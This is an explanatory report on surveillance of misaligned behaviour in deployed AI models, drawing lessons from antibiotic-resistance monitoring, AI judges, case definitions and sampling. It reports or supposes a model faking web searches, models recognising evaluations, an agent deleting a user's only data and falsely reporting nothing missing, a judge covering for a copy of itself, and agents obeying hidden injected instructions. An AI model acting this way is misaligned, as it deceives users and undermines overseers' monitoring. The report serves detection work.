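# Detecting new forms of misalignment in deployed AI: surveillance methods and lessons from antimicrobial resistance

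## Why released models need surveillance, and why antibiotic resistance is a useful comparison

In public health, surveillance means continuously and systematically collecting and analysing data in order to act on them. Surveillance of deployed AI applies this to models already in use, so that developers, regulators and others who can act learn early when a model begins to fail in a new way. Most of these models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents", systems that work through long tasks on their own, running commands, editing files or searching the web.

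Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what a model's developer, its user or the public could legitimately want, beyond a plain lack of ability. For example, a chatbot is misaligned if it pretends to have looked something up, but not if it merely gets a hard sum wrong. For surveillance, one bad answer matters less than a failure mode, which is a recurring kind of misbehaviour with a common description. Developers test for the failure modes they know, but new ones are harder to detect because nobody has written tests for them yet.

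Medicine has long dealt with a similar problem, antimicrobial resistance, which is a microbe's ability to survive a drug that used to kill it or stop its growth. An antibiotic that worked well when it came on the market may fail years later, in some places before others. Health services detect this by repeatedly testing samples from patients.

### What testing before release misses

The most obvious problem with testing before release is that it can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of including it, while a service that handles 100 million conversations would produce around ten cases on average. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, gives a catastrophic failure of this frequency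 as an example of what its pre-release method would probably miss.

More testing reduces the chance of encountering a new kind of failure but doesn't eliminate it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compares this to estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist records belongs to a species not yet on the list. The classic estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of all sightings that belong to species seen exactly once. So if 1,000 test sessions have turned up 50 kinds of failure that each occurred in only one session, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 5%. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this chance never rises as testing continues and tends towards zero. They also provide a running upper limit on it, which developers can check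 after every session to decide when to stop testing.

An AI judge (a language model that reads transcripts and marks misbehaviour) picked out the failures in 5,001 real sessions of coding agents, and the researchers grouped its descriptions into 538 categories. Even with perfect labels, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average before it could certify that fewer than one session in ten would bring a new kind of failure. The figure depends on how finely one divides the categories, and it counts a trivial slip the same as a deleted database. Still, it shows that a developer can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear but cannot show that none remain.

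The number also applies only to the kind of use that the testers sampled. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones if the tester knows how large it is, but the tester does not know this for uses that nobody foresaw. Williams and colleagues point out that ordinary test suites are even further from real use, since they consist largely of prompts that staff wrote by hand, generated artificially or picked because they tend to provoke failures.

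To predict how a new model will behave after release, OpenAI researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed noticeably after release, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. But its forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

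One large error involved a failure mode that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It had appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that a rehearsal would have exposed it before that model's release. But for GPT-5.4, when the failure was already documented, the rehearsal predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the rate in actual use was 35.2, about twenty times the forecast. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the rehearsal environment and the live product.

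The rehearsal covers a single reply, so it may also miss how a user and a model adapt to each other over many turns. This may matter little for chat, since preliminary experiments with more turns brought no meaningful improvement. Agents are harder to rehearse because one session can involve hundreds of actions, each depending on files and outside services that a tester can only partly reproduce.

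Developers also change models after launch by revising the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and making other adjustments. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates over time and found that the typical variation while a single model was in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although the biggest jumps came with new models. They could not separate the effect of the developer's adjustments from that of changing use. Either way, a result from launch day may be out of date a few weeks later.

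### What is missing after release

Surveillance differs from both testing before release and the filters that developers place around a running model. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), an article on AI in health care, describes all three. Before release, developers and a few public institutes deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. During use, automatic classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs. Each classifier checks one message at a time, immediately, against preset criteria. It can protect the user in that conversation, but it misses failure modes that fit none of the criteria. Surveillance usually comes too late for the first users affected, but it is valuable because it connects their cases and prompts someone to protect other users.

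Released models get little surveillance, at least in health care. According to *Alignment Plausibility*, systematic monitoring of psychological outcomes remains rare except for acute dangers such as suicide, which are visible and expose developers to lawsuits. User complaints and sentinel events (single grave events that prompt an inquiry) are unlikely to be enough on their own, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026).

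The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published an inventory of the gaps in monitoring deployed AI in general, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research. The report sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. Misalignment has no category of its own, and questions about deceptive models fall under security.

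The most basic gap is the lack of trusted standards. Participants reported that it is often unclear what to monitor. They wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a response, and some did not know what the plan was after an anomaly was found. Verified correct answers for checking a model's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. Human reviewers may not keep up with the volume. The obvious alternative is to use a second model as judge, but it is then unclear how to combine human and model judgments.

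Organisations also share information poorly. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes the lack of a central body to receive reports, and the existing incident databases each use their own criteria. One participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Companies have little incentive to share because monitoring costs money, competitors are moving fast, and disclosure can cause legal trouble.

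This is evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common or serious each gap is, and the literature review only covered papers up to June 2025. OpenAI's study of its own traffic came a year later and fills some of the gaps for one company. It does not supply the missing standards or central body, both of which people monitoring antibiotic resistance have had to build.

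### How the surveillance of antibiotic resistance works

Surveillance of antibiotic resistance starts when a person feels ill and seeks care. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *GLASS manual for antimicrobial resistance surveillance in common bacteria causing human infection* (2023) sets out the steps that follow. GLASS is WHO's Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System. A clinician who suspects an infection takes a specimen, such as blood or urine. A laboratory tries to grow bacteria from it and identifies the species. The microbe grown from one patient's specimen and kept for testing is called an isolate. In susceptibility testing, the laboratory exposes the isolate to several antibiotics and records which ones still work. The doctor needs this result to treat the patient, so much of the data for surveillance comes from work that hospitals do anyway.

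Participating hospitals and clinics serve as surveillance sites. They send their test results, with some patient details, to a national coordinating centre, which compiles them and sends national data to WHO once a year. A national reference laboratory supports the sites, checks the quality of their testing and investigates unusual results.

WHO accepts resistance data in two forms, isolate-based and sample-based. Suppose doctors send in 1,000 blood samples, 100 of them grow the bacterium *E. coli*, and 40 of those isolates resist a certain drug. Isolate-based data cover only the 100 and give a resistance rate of 40%. Sample-based data cover all 1,000, so they also show that 4% of the tested patients had a resistant *E. coli* infection. WHO encourages countries to send sample-based data. Similarly, a developer that kept only the conversations flagged as failures could calculate what share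 of its failures were of a given type, but not how often users met them. Neither form of WHO data counts people who treat themselves at home or buy drugs over the counter.

Routine reporting in GLASS covers a fixed list of bacteria and drugs. New forms of resistance are handled separately, through the reference laboratory's investigation of odd results and a WHO channel for emerging resistance. This matters for AI surveillance modeled on GLASS, because the system's yearly statistics mostly track known threats.

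WHO launched GLASS in 2015. According to WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), 25 countries reported resistance data for 2016, the first year of collection, and 104 countries, with over 70% of the world's population, did so for 2023. Participation is uneven, from 10 of 11 countries in the South-East Asia region to 7 of 35 in the Americas. WHO's score for the completeness of national data was 53.8% across the 104 countries. In *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report*, a commentary for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Gwen Knight explains that the score reflects, among other things, how many of the infection types a country reports on and how fully it describes the patients. Only 48 of the 104 countries had every core component that WHO recommends, including quality checks on laboratories.

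Even so, health authorities can use the system's findings. WHO estimates that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. In bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of illness in hospitals, resistance to the powerful antibiotic imipenem rose by about 15% a year between 2018 and 2023. The resistance levels deserve more caution than the trends, because countries that test few patients tend to test the sickest. Knight argues that a measured increase is probably real, because wider testing should have reduced this bias over time. It is encouraging for AI that a surveillance system missing about half of its data can still detect a change.

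### The comparison and its limits

Researchers have begun to borrow from public health. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which calls its attempt exploratory, applies epidemiologists' methods for correcting for late reports and separating a steady background from a sudden surge to records of AI incidents. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) likens existing tools for tracking a model's performance to disease surveillance. It proposes using patterns of misalignment across many outputs to judge individual outputs, much as a doctor uses population data to make decisions about one patient.

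Testing samples for antibiotic resistance can reveal a problem while most of the harm is still avoidable, because a test needs only a sample, whatever happens to the patient afterwards. Incident records, by contrast, start only after somebody has noticed harm. The closest equivalent to this testing in AI is regularly reading transcripts from ordinary use. The table compares the two approaches part by part.

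| Antibiotic resistance | Deployed AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate from one patient | Transcript of one conversation or agent session | A laboratory can retest an isolate; a model given the same prompt twice may answer differently |
| Laboratory running a susceptibility test | AI judge reading the transcript | The laboratory measures growth; the judge interprets text |
| Resistance to a particular drug | Failure mode | The drugs to test are known in advance; many failure modes are not |
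| Hospital or clinic | Deployment, meaning one product or organisation in which the model is at work | A hospital sees only people who seek care; a deployment can log all its users |
| National centre and GLASS | No settled counterpart | Rao and colleagues record the lack of a central body for reports |

Some differences go deeper than loose matches, and they change what a surveillance system for AI would have to do.

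Antibiotic resistance spreads from patient to patient and usually takes years to become common, but an update to a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers, can change its behaviour for every user on the same day. A yearly report like those from GLASS would come far too late. Each transcript also needs a label with the exact model version and settings so that analysts can trace a sudden change to its cause.

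The remedies also differ. No health authority can recall a resistant strain, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model or return to the previous version, so early detection can end a failure mode. This is no longer true once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), because anyone with the right hardware can then copy and run the model. A participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Surveillance can still help developers warn users and improve the next release, but they have to rely more on testing before publication.

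In GLASS, hospitals pass data to public authorities, and antibiotic makers do not control it. AI transcripts, by contrast, are held by the company under scrutiny. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the best evidence for how a model will behave comes from private data that only developers have. They tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat missed the true rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful for chat, but the approach is untested for agents. Privacy law and promises to business customers also make it harder to share logs, and even OpenAI's own analysis of ChatGPT left out business accounts and temporary chats. As long as outsiders cannot examine the logs, they cannot treat a company's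 silence about a failure mode as evidence that it is absent.

Finally, a language model, unlike bacteria, might behave differently because it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real traffic. They relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not that it acts on the difference unprompted. In alignment tests, however, GPT-5.2 also remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. A good result on a test of a model is therefore weaker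 evidence than a good result on an antibiotic susceptibility test, and surveillance has to draw on ordinary use, with as few signs as possible that the model is being monitored.

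## Defining a case and making laboratories agree on it

Surveillance compares counts between places and over time, so everyone counting cases must use the same definition. For antibiotic resistance, this requires a standard test, a shared cut-off for interpreting the result, and regular checks that laboratories get the same result from the same microbe. AI has rough equivalents, though most exist only in research projects.

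### How microbiology laboratories make results comparable

Laboratories commonly test an isolate by disc diffusion. *Change of Antibiotic Susceptibility Testing Guidelines from CLSI to EUCAST* (Wolfensberger, Sax and colleagues, 2013) describes how the laboratory serving University Hospital Zurich did it. Staff took bacteria from an overnight culture, diluted them to a standard density and spread them on a plate of standard nutrient jelly. They then added small discs, each holding a fixed dose of one antibiotic. After 16 to 18 hours at 35°C, bacteria covered the plate except for a clear circle around each disc whose drug had stopped them. A wider circle means less of the drug is needed to stop the bacteria.

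A doctor can't tell from the diameter alone whether the drug will work, so the laboratory compares it with a breakpoint, the cut-off that separates susceptible isolates from resistant ones, sometimes with an intermediate group between them. Laboratories that directly measure how much of a drug stops growth use breakpoints expressed as drug concentrations. The two main bodies that publish breakpoints are the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), based in the United States, and the European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST). Their experts consider how susceptible a species normally is, what level the drug reaches in a patient's body, and how treated patients fare. The two bodies weigh this evidence by different methods, so their breakpoints often differ. According to *Navigating the network* (Robillard, Sundermann and colleagues, 2024), GLASS accepts results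 interpreted by either body's criteria or by those of the US Food and Drug Administration.

When the Zurich laboratory switched from CLSI's 2009 criteria to EUCAST's on 1 July 2011, the change hid an improvement in how often the antibiotic meropenem worked against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients. Under the old criteria, an isolate counted as susceptible if the circle without bacterial growth around the antibiotic disk was at least 16 mm wide. EUCAST required 24 mm. In the year before the switch, 79.7% of isolates counted as susceptible, and in the year after it 78.3% did. When Wolfensberger and colleagues applied the old criteria to the second year's 282 isolates, 88.1% were susceptible, about eight percentage points more than the year before.

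The switch exaggerated a decline in the susceptibility of *E. coli* to the drug cefepime. Susceptibility appeared to fall from 97.1% to 93.1%, but under the old criteria it fell only to 95.8%, a drop that chance could explain. Most combinations of species and drug hardly changed, because few isolates lay between the two cut-offs. The researchers could make these comparisons only because the laboratory had kept the diameters as well as the classifications.

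Each body also revises its own breakpoints. *Breakpoint drift* (Sallam, 2025) compares CLSI's 2015 and 2025 editions. For ciprofloxacin and the group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, the smallest circle at which bacteria count as susceptible grew from 21 mm to 26 mm. Hospitals adopt such revisions at different times. *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact among Hospitals* (Nkwata, England and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a potential threat to US national estimates. Sallam proposes that every published result name the breakpoint edition it used, and that laboratories retest stored isolates by current criteria where they can.

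A laboratory can also apply the right breakpoint to a bad measurement, for example because a batch of discs has lost strength. To catch this, staff test a control strain, a microbe whose response they already know. If its result falls outside the accepted range, they look for the fault before trusting patients' results. The review *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* recommends testing the control strain daily, or less often once a laboratory performs consistently.

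Control strains show whether a laboratory agrees with its own past results. External quality assessment tests whether laboratories agree with each other. An organiser sends them all the same microbes without disclosing the expected results. In June 2025, 977 laboratories in 29 European countries received the same six strains. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, in *‘Summary report on EARS-Net EQA 2025’ published* (2026), reports that 895 of them replied and that 94.4% of nearly 57,000 interpretations were correct. Laboratories falsely reported resistance in 2.6% of interpretations and susceptibility in 3.0%. The organisers call a false report of susceptibility a "very major error", since a doctor relying on it might prescribe a drug that fails.

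In the 2024 round, Helwigh and Rebelo (2025), in *External quality assessment (EQA) of the performance of laboratories*, classed a result as easy if it lay far from the breakpoint and difficult if it lay close to one or if the breakpoint had recently changed. Laboratories lost more points for errors on easy results. Helwigh and Rebelo also sent out one troublesome *E. coli* strain for the third year running and found no improvement for an important family of antibiotics, so external assessment can reveal an error without correcting it. According to *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance*, South Korea's quality control centre sends out about five strains each quarter, and a participant that scores below 90% must investigate the cause and report what it has changed.

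Much of the world lacks such checks. WHO's core components include quality assurance for the national reference laboratory and the wider network, and adherence to international test standards. Only 48 of the 104 countries in GLASS had the full set of core components, but the others still sent data. AI surveillance could likewise start with imperfect laboratories, provided that everybody can see each one's shortcomings.

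### Writing the definition

For AI, a written case definition serves the same purpose as the breakpoint in resistance testing. It is hardest to write when the user's request was unclear. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up the project folder so that the tests run". The agent deletes a subfolder called "old_results", which turns out to hold the only copy of a month's measurements. One reader may call this misalignment, another a lack of ability, and a third a reasonable interpretation of a careless request.

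*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest existing rule, which comes from a joint exercise of government AI institutes. Some of the exercise's tasks were harmless but underspecified, such as sending information to a person when several contacts share that name. An agent passed if it finished the task without harm or asked for the missing information. It failed if it refused outright, could not operate its tools, or did something potentially harmful because it misunderstood the task or did not ask.

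By this rule the deletion is a failure, but so is a crash. That makes sense in a test of whether agents are fit for use. In surveillance for misalignment, however, a broken file tool would then look like an outbreak. A narrower definition of "unauthorised deletion" could require all of the following:

- The agent deleted or overwrote a file that existed before the session.
- Neither the user nor the standing instructions had named that file or a category to which it plainly belongs.
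- The user had not agreed to the deletion beforehand.

The case definition would exclude deletions of files that the project's own tools can regenerate, deletions caused by a faulty tool, and obvious slips such as a mistyped path, which laboratories could count separately as errors of ability. It would also exclude sessions in which the agent only discussed a deletion. The criteria don't mention the agent's intent, because a reader can identify a command in a transcript much more reliably than a motive.

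The definition also needs a severity scale. Here, 1 means the user can restore the files within minutes, 2 means restoring them takes considerable work, 3 means they cannot be restored, and 4 means the loss also harms other people. The table applies the definition and the scale to variants of the example.

| What the agent did | Case? | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether it could delete "old_results" | No | None |
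| Deleted temporary files that the tests recreate | No | None |
| Deleted "old_results", of which the user had a backup | Yes | 1 |
| Deleted one file from it for good, then stopped to ask | Yes | 3 |
| Deleted the only copy and reported that nothing was missing | Yes, and also a case of false reporting | 3 |
| Issued the command, after which the transcript breaks off | Undetermined | Unknown |

Readers without a written rule would disagree about the fourth row. In the joint exercise, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished. The last row needs its own label because readers forced to choose would have to count missing information as a case or a non-case. Seah and colleagues gave such a label to their human readers but not to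 their AI judges.

This scale grades actual harm, so an incident scores 1 instead of 3 if the user had a backup, even though the agent behaved identically. *Toward AI epidemiology* instead proposes grading the harm that could follow if an AI's conclusion were wrong and someone acted on it, using a scale fixed before data collection starts. Potential harm is more useful for early warning because the next user may have no backup. Actual harm matters more for deciding whom to help first, so a laboratory would do well to record both.

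Specific criteria like these seem to make judges agree. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two AI judges from different developers explained failures in 360 runs by teams of robots. They agreed 93–97% of the time on labels that described what happened to a piece of information, such as "never shared" or "ignored". They agreed 80% of the time on the vaguer label "wrong reasoning", but chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, because two judges often agree by accident when most runs get the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was (80 − 76) / (100 − 76), or about 0.17.

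Choosing among many failure modes is harder than deciding whether a single one occurred. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two AI annotators chose which failure mode had occurred in an agent's run, and their kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six kinds of task. Long transcripts also make agreement harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The judges were good at detecting some problems, such as damage to the agent's working environment, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action from start to finish. The second criterion for unauthorised deletion has the same weakness, because the user may have given permission hundreds of steps earlier.

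The exclusion for sessions that merely mention a deletion also has a precedent. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a system of several cooperating models. The original judge had flagged false statements even when a model was only reporting a teammate's mistake, because its definition lacked a line excluding such reports. Three new judges labelled the same outputs. When any mention of the false statement counted, each agreed fairly well with the original judge (kappa 0.65 to 0.72). When a model had to assert the statement itself, agreement fell to between 0.36 and 0.41.

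### How a change of judge can look like an outbreak

Even with a good definition, changing the judge that applies it can change the count. Suppose coding agents run 100,000 sessions a week and 100 of these contain an unauthorised deletion. The laboratory replaces its judge with a newer model that finds true cases equally well but is slightly more likely to flag sessions without one.

| | Old judge | New judge |
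|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of true cases flagged) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of innocent sessions flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| True cases flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Innocent sessions flagged | 100 | 500 |
| Total flagged | 190 | 590 |
| Positive predictive value (share of flags that are true cases) | 47% | 15% |

Reported cases have tripled although the agents behave exactly as before. The difference in specificity between the judges, 99.9% against 99.5%, matters here because innocent sessions outnumber true cases by about a thousand to one, though it would look trivial in most published comparisons. The error can also go the other way, as it did in Zurich. If the laboratory switched from the new judge back to the old one in a week when true cases doubled to 200, it would flag 180 of them and 100 innocent sessions, so its count would fall from 590 to 280 during a real outbreak.

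Judges in actual use differ by much more than this. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), five AI judges rated how well coding agents decided when to stop, and their average ratings ranged from 2.63 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 4.

A laboratory can fix the judge, its instructions and its settings, and record the version of each with every result, but many judges are hosted models that their developers can alter without notice. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) proposes using a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, which serve the same purpose as a control strain. The judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals while it scores new material. The anchors never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. When the main scores and the anchor scores trigger alarms at around the same time, the method attributes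 the change to the judge.

In experiments, the method detected an unannounced change from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 runs and never misclassified it as a change in the product. When Yitao Li instead made the judge's instructions stricter, the method correctly identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test each time a new result arrives, a common industry practice, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

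These tests used quality ratings, and the Gemini change shifted the ratings by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in the judge is harder to detect when the failures it looks for are rare. If the laboratory used 200 ordinary harmless sessions as anchors, the old judge in the example above would wrongly flag 0.2 of them on average and the new judge would flag one, so the laboratory would probably not notice the change. Anchors close to the boundary of the case definition would work better, such as a session in which an agent deletes a file just after receiving vague permission. External quality assessment includes difficult strains for the same reason.

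Before replacing a judge, a laboratory can also run the old and new ones on the same stored transcripts, much as the Zurich researchers reread their diameters. This is easier for AI than for bacteria because transcripts don't have to be frozen or cultured again. The old judge must still be available, so a model with published weights is safer for long-term comparisons because the laboratory can keep its own copy.

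Even a judge that never changes may become less accurate as the agents change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested unchanging AI judges on bug fixes by 35 versions of a coding agent, using software tests to determine which fixes worked. The judges accepted failed fixes more often when a more capable model had written them. Anchors cannot reveal this loss of accuracy because they contain only old outputs.

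A laboratory can correct for the judge's errors mathematically, but the result can be far off if the error rates it uses are inaccurate. The share of sessions that a judge flags equals its false positive rate plus the true rate multiplied by (sensitivity − false positive rate), and the laboratory can solve this for the true rate. With the new judge's figures, (0.590% − 0.5%) / (0.90 − 0.005) gives the correct answer, 0.1%. But if the laboratory had put the false positive rate at 0.4%, the result would be 0.21%, more than double the true rate. When Jiapeng Li applied the correction using error rates measured on the previous version of an agent, the average error in comparisons between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

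It is safer for people to check a sample of current outputs, as Jiapeng Li also recommends. In the example, they might read 100 of the 590 flagged sessions and find about 15 true cases, which suggests that the flags contain about 90. The old judge's 190 flags lead to the same estimate, so the apparent outbreak disappears. To find cases that the judge missed, people also have to read some sessions it did not flag, which takes far more work when cases are rare.

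### Sending every laboratory the same transcripts

In AI, a "laboratory" could be a developer's safety team, a government institute or a university group. In an external assessment, an organizer would send them all the same unlabeled transcripts and compare their answers with labels agreed on beforehand.

The joint exercise is the closest governments have come. The institutes set up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in 2024, and it has since published a guide to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Seah and colleagues gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each language, involving fraud or leaks of private information, and had two other models judge the results. People then labelled the same runs. One judge disagreed with them on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually too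 lenient, though in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than the human labellers. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so testing a judge only on English transcripts would overstate how well it works in other languages.

The exercise compared judges with people but did little to compare institutes with one another, because each institute labelled its own languages and only the English set had readers from several countries. Even so, readers sometimes disagreed about whether the same run showed harm. Some forced a pass or fail onto unclear cases, while others readily marked them as impossible to assess. The institutes concluded that evaluators should resolve ambiguities in the tasks before testing starts, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

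*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) provides most of what such a set of transcripts would need. Two people independently labelled 120 runs of customer-service agents on three questions. They then clarified the criteria, relabelled one question, whether the agent had complied with policy, and settled the remaining differences in writing. The published material includes both sets of original labels, the reasons for the final ones, and the exact versions of the criteria and judges. But both annotators worked for the same company, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would read the criteria in the same way.

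The agreed labels are uncertain because people disagree about how to label transcripts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people who checked AI responses for violations of written rules agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, and the AI judge agreed with them at 0.71. An assessment that expected much closer agreement from a judge would test whether it copied one group's opinions. Organisers could instead follow the European practice and give little weight to errors on transcripts the human readers disagreed on.

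Each round would also need fresh transcripts. Old transcripts may end up in the training data of new judges, which could then repeat the published answers, and old transcripts don't show how the latest agents behave. Reusing a few unpublished transcripts, as the European organisers do with difficult strains, would show whether laboratories improve.

Laboratories can pool their results only if they record them in the same form, and two proposals address this. One is MedLog, which Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe in *A global log for medical AI*. It makes a record each time a medical AI model runs. The record's nine fields cover technical details such as the time; the model and its version; the user; the patient or other subject; the inputs; the model's intermediate steps; its outputs; the eventual outcome; and any feedback. They tried MedLog in four deployments in Switzerland,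 Vietnam and the United States. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the records showed that the model's estimate of risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results grew older, even for patients who went on to deteriorate. Staff could not see this failure at the bedside.

The eight fields in *Toward AI epidemiology* are less technical. They record what an expert asked, what the AI concluded and why, how serious an error would be, two scores from an AI judge, whether the expert overrode the AI, and what replaced its advice. One score measures whether the conclusion follows the applicable policy, and the other measures whether evidence supports the reasons given. MedLog suits surveillance better because it identifies the model version and keeps the inputs. Neither format has separate fields for the versions of the judge and the case definition. Surveillance would need both fields, for the same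 reason that Sallam wants resistance data to include the breakpoint edition.

### When the judge resembles the model it watches

An AI judge may share the faults of the model it watches. If both come from one developer, similar training may have led both to treat deleting "old_results" as sensible tidying. More worryingly, a judge might recognise a copy of itself and deliberately not report the problem. *Toward AI epidemiology* concedes a circularity in having one opaque model assess another. Its proposed safeguards, such as explicit scoring rules and reference documents, make the scores more consistent but not necessarily correct.

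The usual reply is to use several judges from different developers. If three judges each miss 10% of cases, all three will miss the same case only one time in a thousand if their mistakes are unrelated, but one time in ten if they all miss the same cases.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary bias among judges from the same developer is less of a problem than one might fear. The two main judges in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) were both versions of Anthropic's Claude. They agreed with each other on 80% of 184 messages, no more than they did with judges from other developers, and the researchers found no judge that favoured its own developer's models. However, the judges were labelling how agents worked together, which a model is unlikely to conceal, so the result may not carry over to misalignment.

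A panel can also be much more accurate than a single judge. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, a committee of judges reached a kappa of 0.918 with the consensus of three people. A single judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.527 and missed 40% of the cases that people had found. Part of the difference is probably due to GPT-4o-mini being a small, old model rather than to the use of several judges. *INFUSE* also warns that measuring only how well the judges agree would not reveal a bias shared by every family of models.

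Jiapeng Li's results suggest this does happen. In a follow-up with a second coding agent, the three judges again tended to accept more failed fixes as the agent's underlying model became more capable. Adding judges would not have removed an error they all shared. Using different judges is still worthwhile, but it only partly answers the objection, and people still need to check some of the cases on which all the judges agree.

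A panel also needs a rule for combining its votes. If one flag is enough to count a session as a case, the panel catches the most cases, but three judges like the new one in the example could produce up to 1,500 false flags a week instead of 500. A majority vote gives a steadier count. Split votes are good candidates for human review, as the check in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* indicates. People rejected the final label on 3 of the 5 messages where the two judges had disagreed, but on only 4 of the 35 where they had agreed.

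None of these studies tested whether a judge is less likely to report a violation when the agent is a copy of itself. An external assessment could test this by including transcripts in which agents built on several developers' models commit the same clear violation. If a judge missed more violations by models in its own family than by other models, and judges from other developers did not show the same difference, the organisers would have good reason to stop using it to monitor that family.

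## Choosing what to sample and how much

Even an accurate judge can find failures only in the transcripts it receives. A large service produces far more conversations than people can check, so whoever runs the surveillance must choose which to examine and how many. The choice depends on the purpose, because a sample that accurately estimates how often a known failure occurs may be poor for detecting a new one.

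### Four ways to sample

Complete sampling covers every case. In medicine this takes active surveillance, in which public health staff contact the laboratories in an area and collect all their results, rather than relying on laboratories to send in reports, as in passive surveillance. According to the National Academies' *Strengthening Surveillance* (2022), active surveillance gives more complete and representative data but costs more. For AI, a judge model could in principle read every logged conversation. The main costs would be computing power and checking the conversations the model flags.

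Random sampling gives every conversation the same chance of selection. It is the simplest way to estimate how common a failure is, and the analyst can calculate the margin of error. But when a failure is rare, nearly all the effort goes into reading harmless conversations.

Risk-weighted sampling takes more conversations from the uses where serious failures seem more likely. Suppose an agent has permission to delete files in 2% of a service's conversations, and serious failures occur in 1 in 1,000 of those conversations and 1 in 100,000 of the others. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 0.3 failures on average, so it would usually contain none. A sample with 5,000 conversations from each group would contain about five.

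The failure rate in that second sample is about 50 per 100,000, some 17 times the true rate across the service. The analyst can correct this by weighting each group's failure rate by its real share of the traffic. With enough data, 2% of 1 in 1,000 plus 98% of 1 in 100,000 gives the right answer, about 3 per 100,000. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, propose a similar approach for text that a model generates in the laboratory. They adapt methods from statistical physics that steer sampling towards unusual outputs to estimate how often those outputs occur. The researcher still needs a way to measure the behaviour that the sampling is steered towards.

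Sentinel sampling closely monitors a few chosen sites over time. These may be sites that represent others or sites where a problem is likely to appear first.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Total cases and rates, including single grave events | Failures that the judge misses or that leave no trace in the logs |
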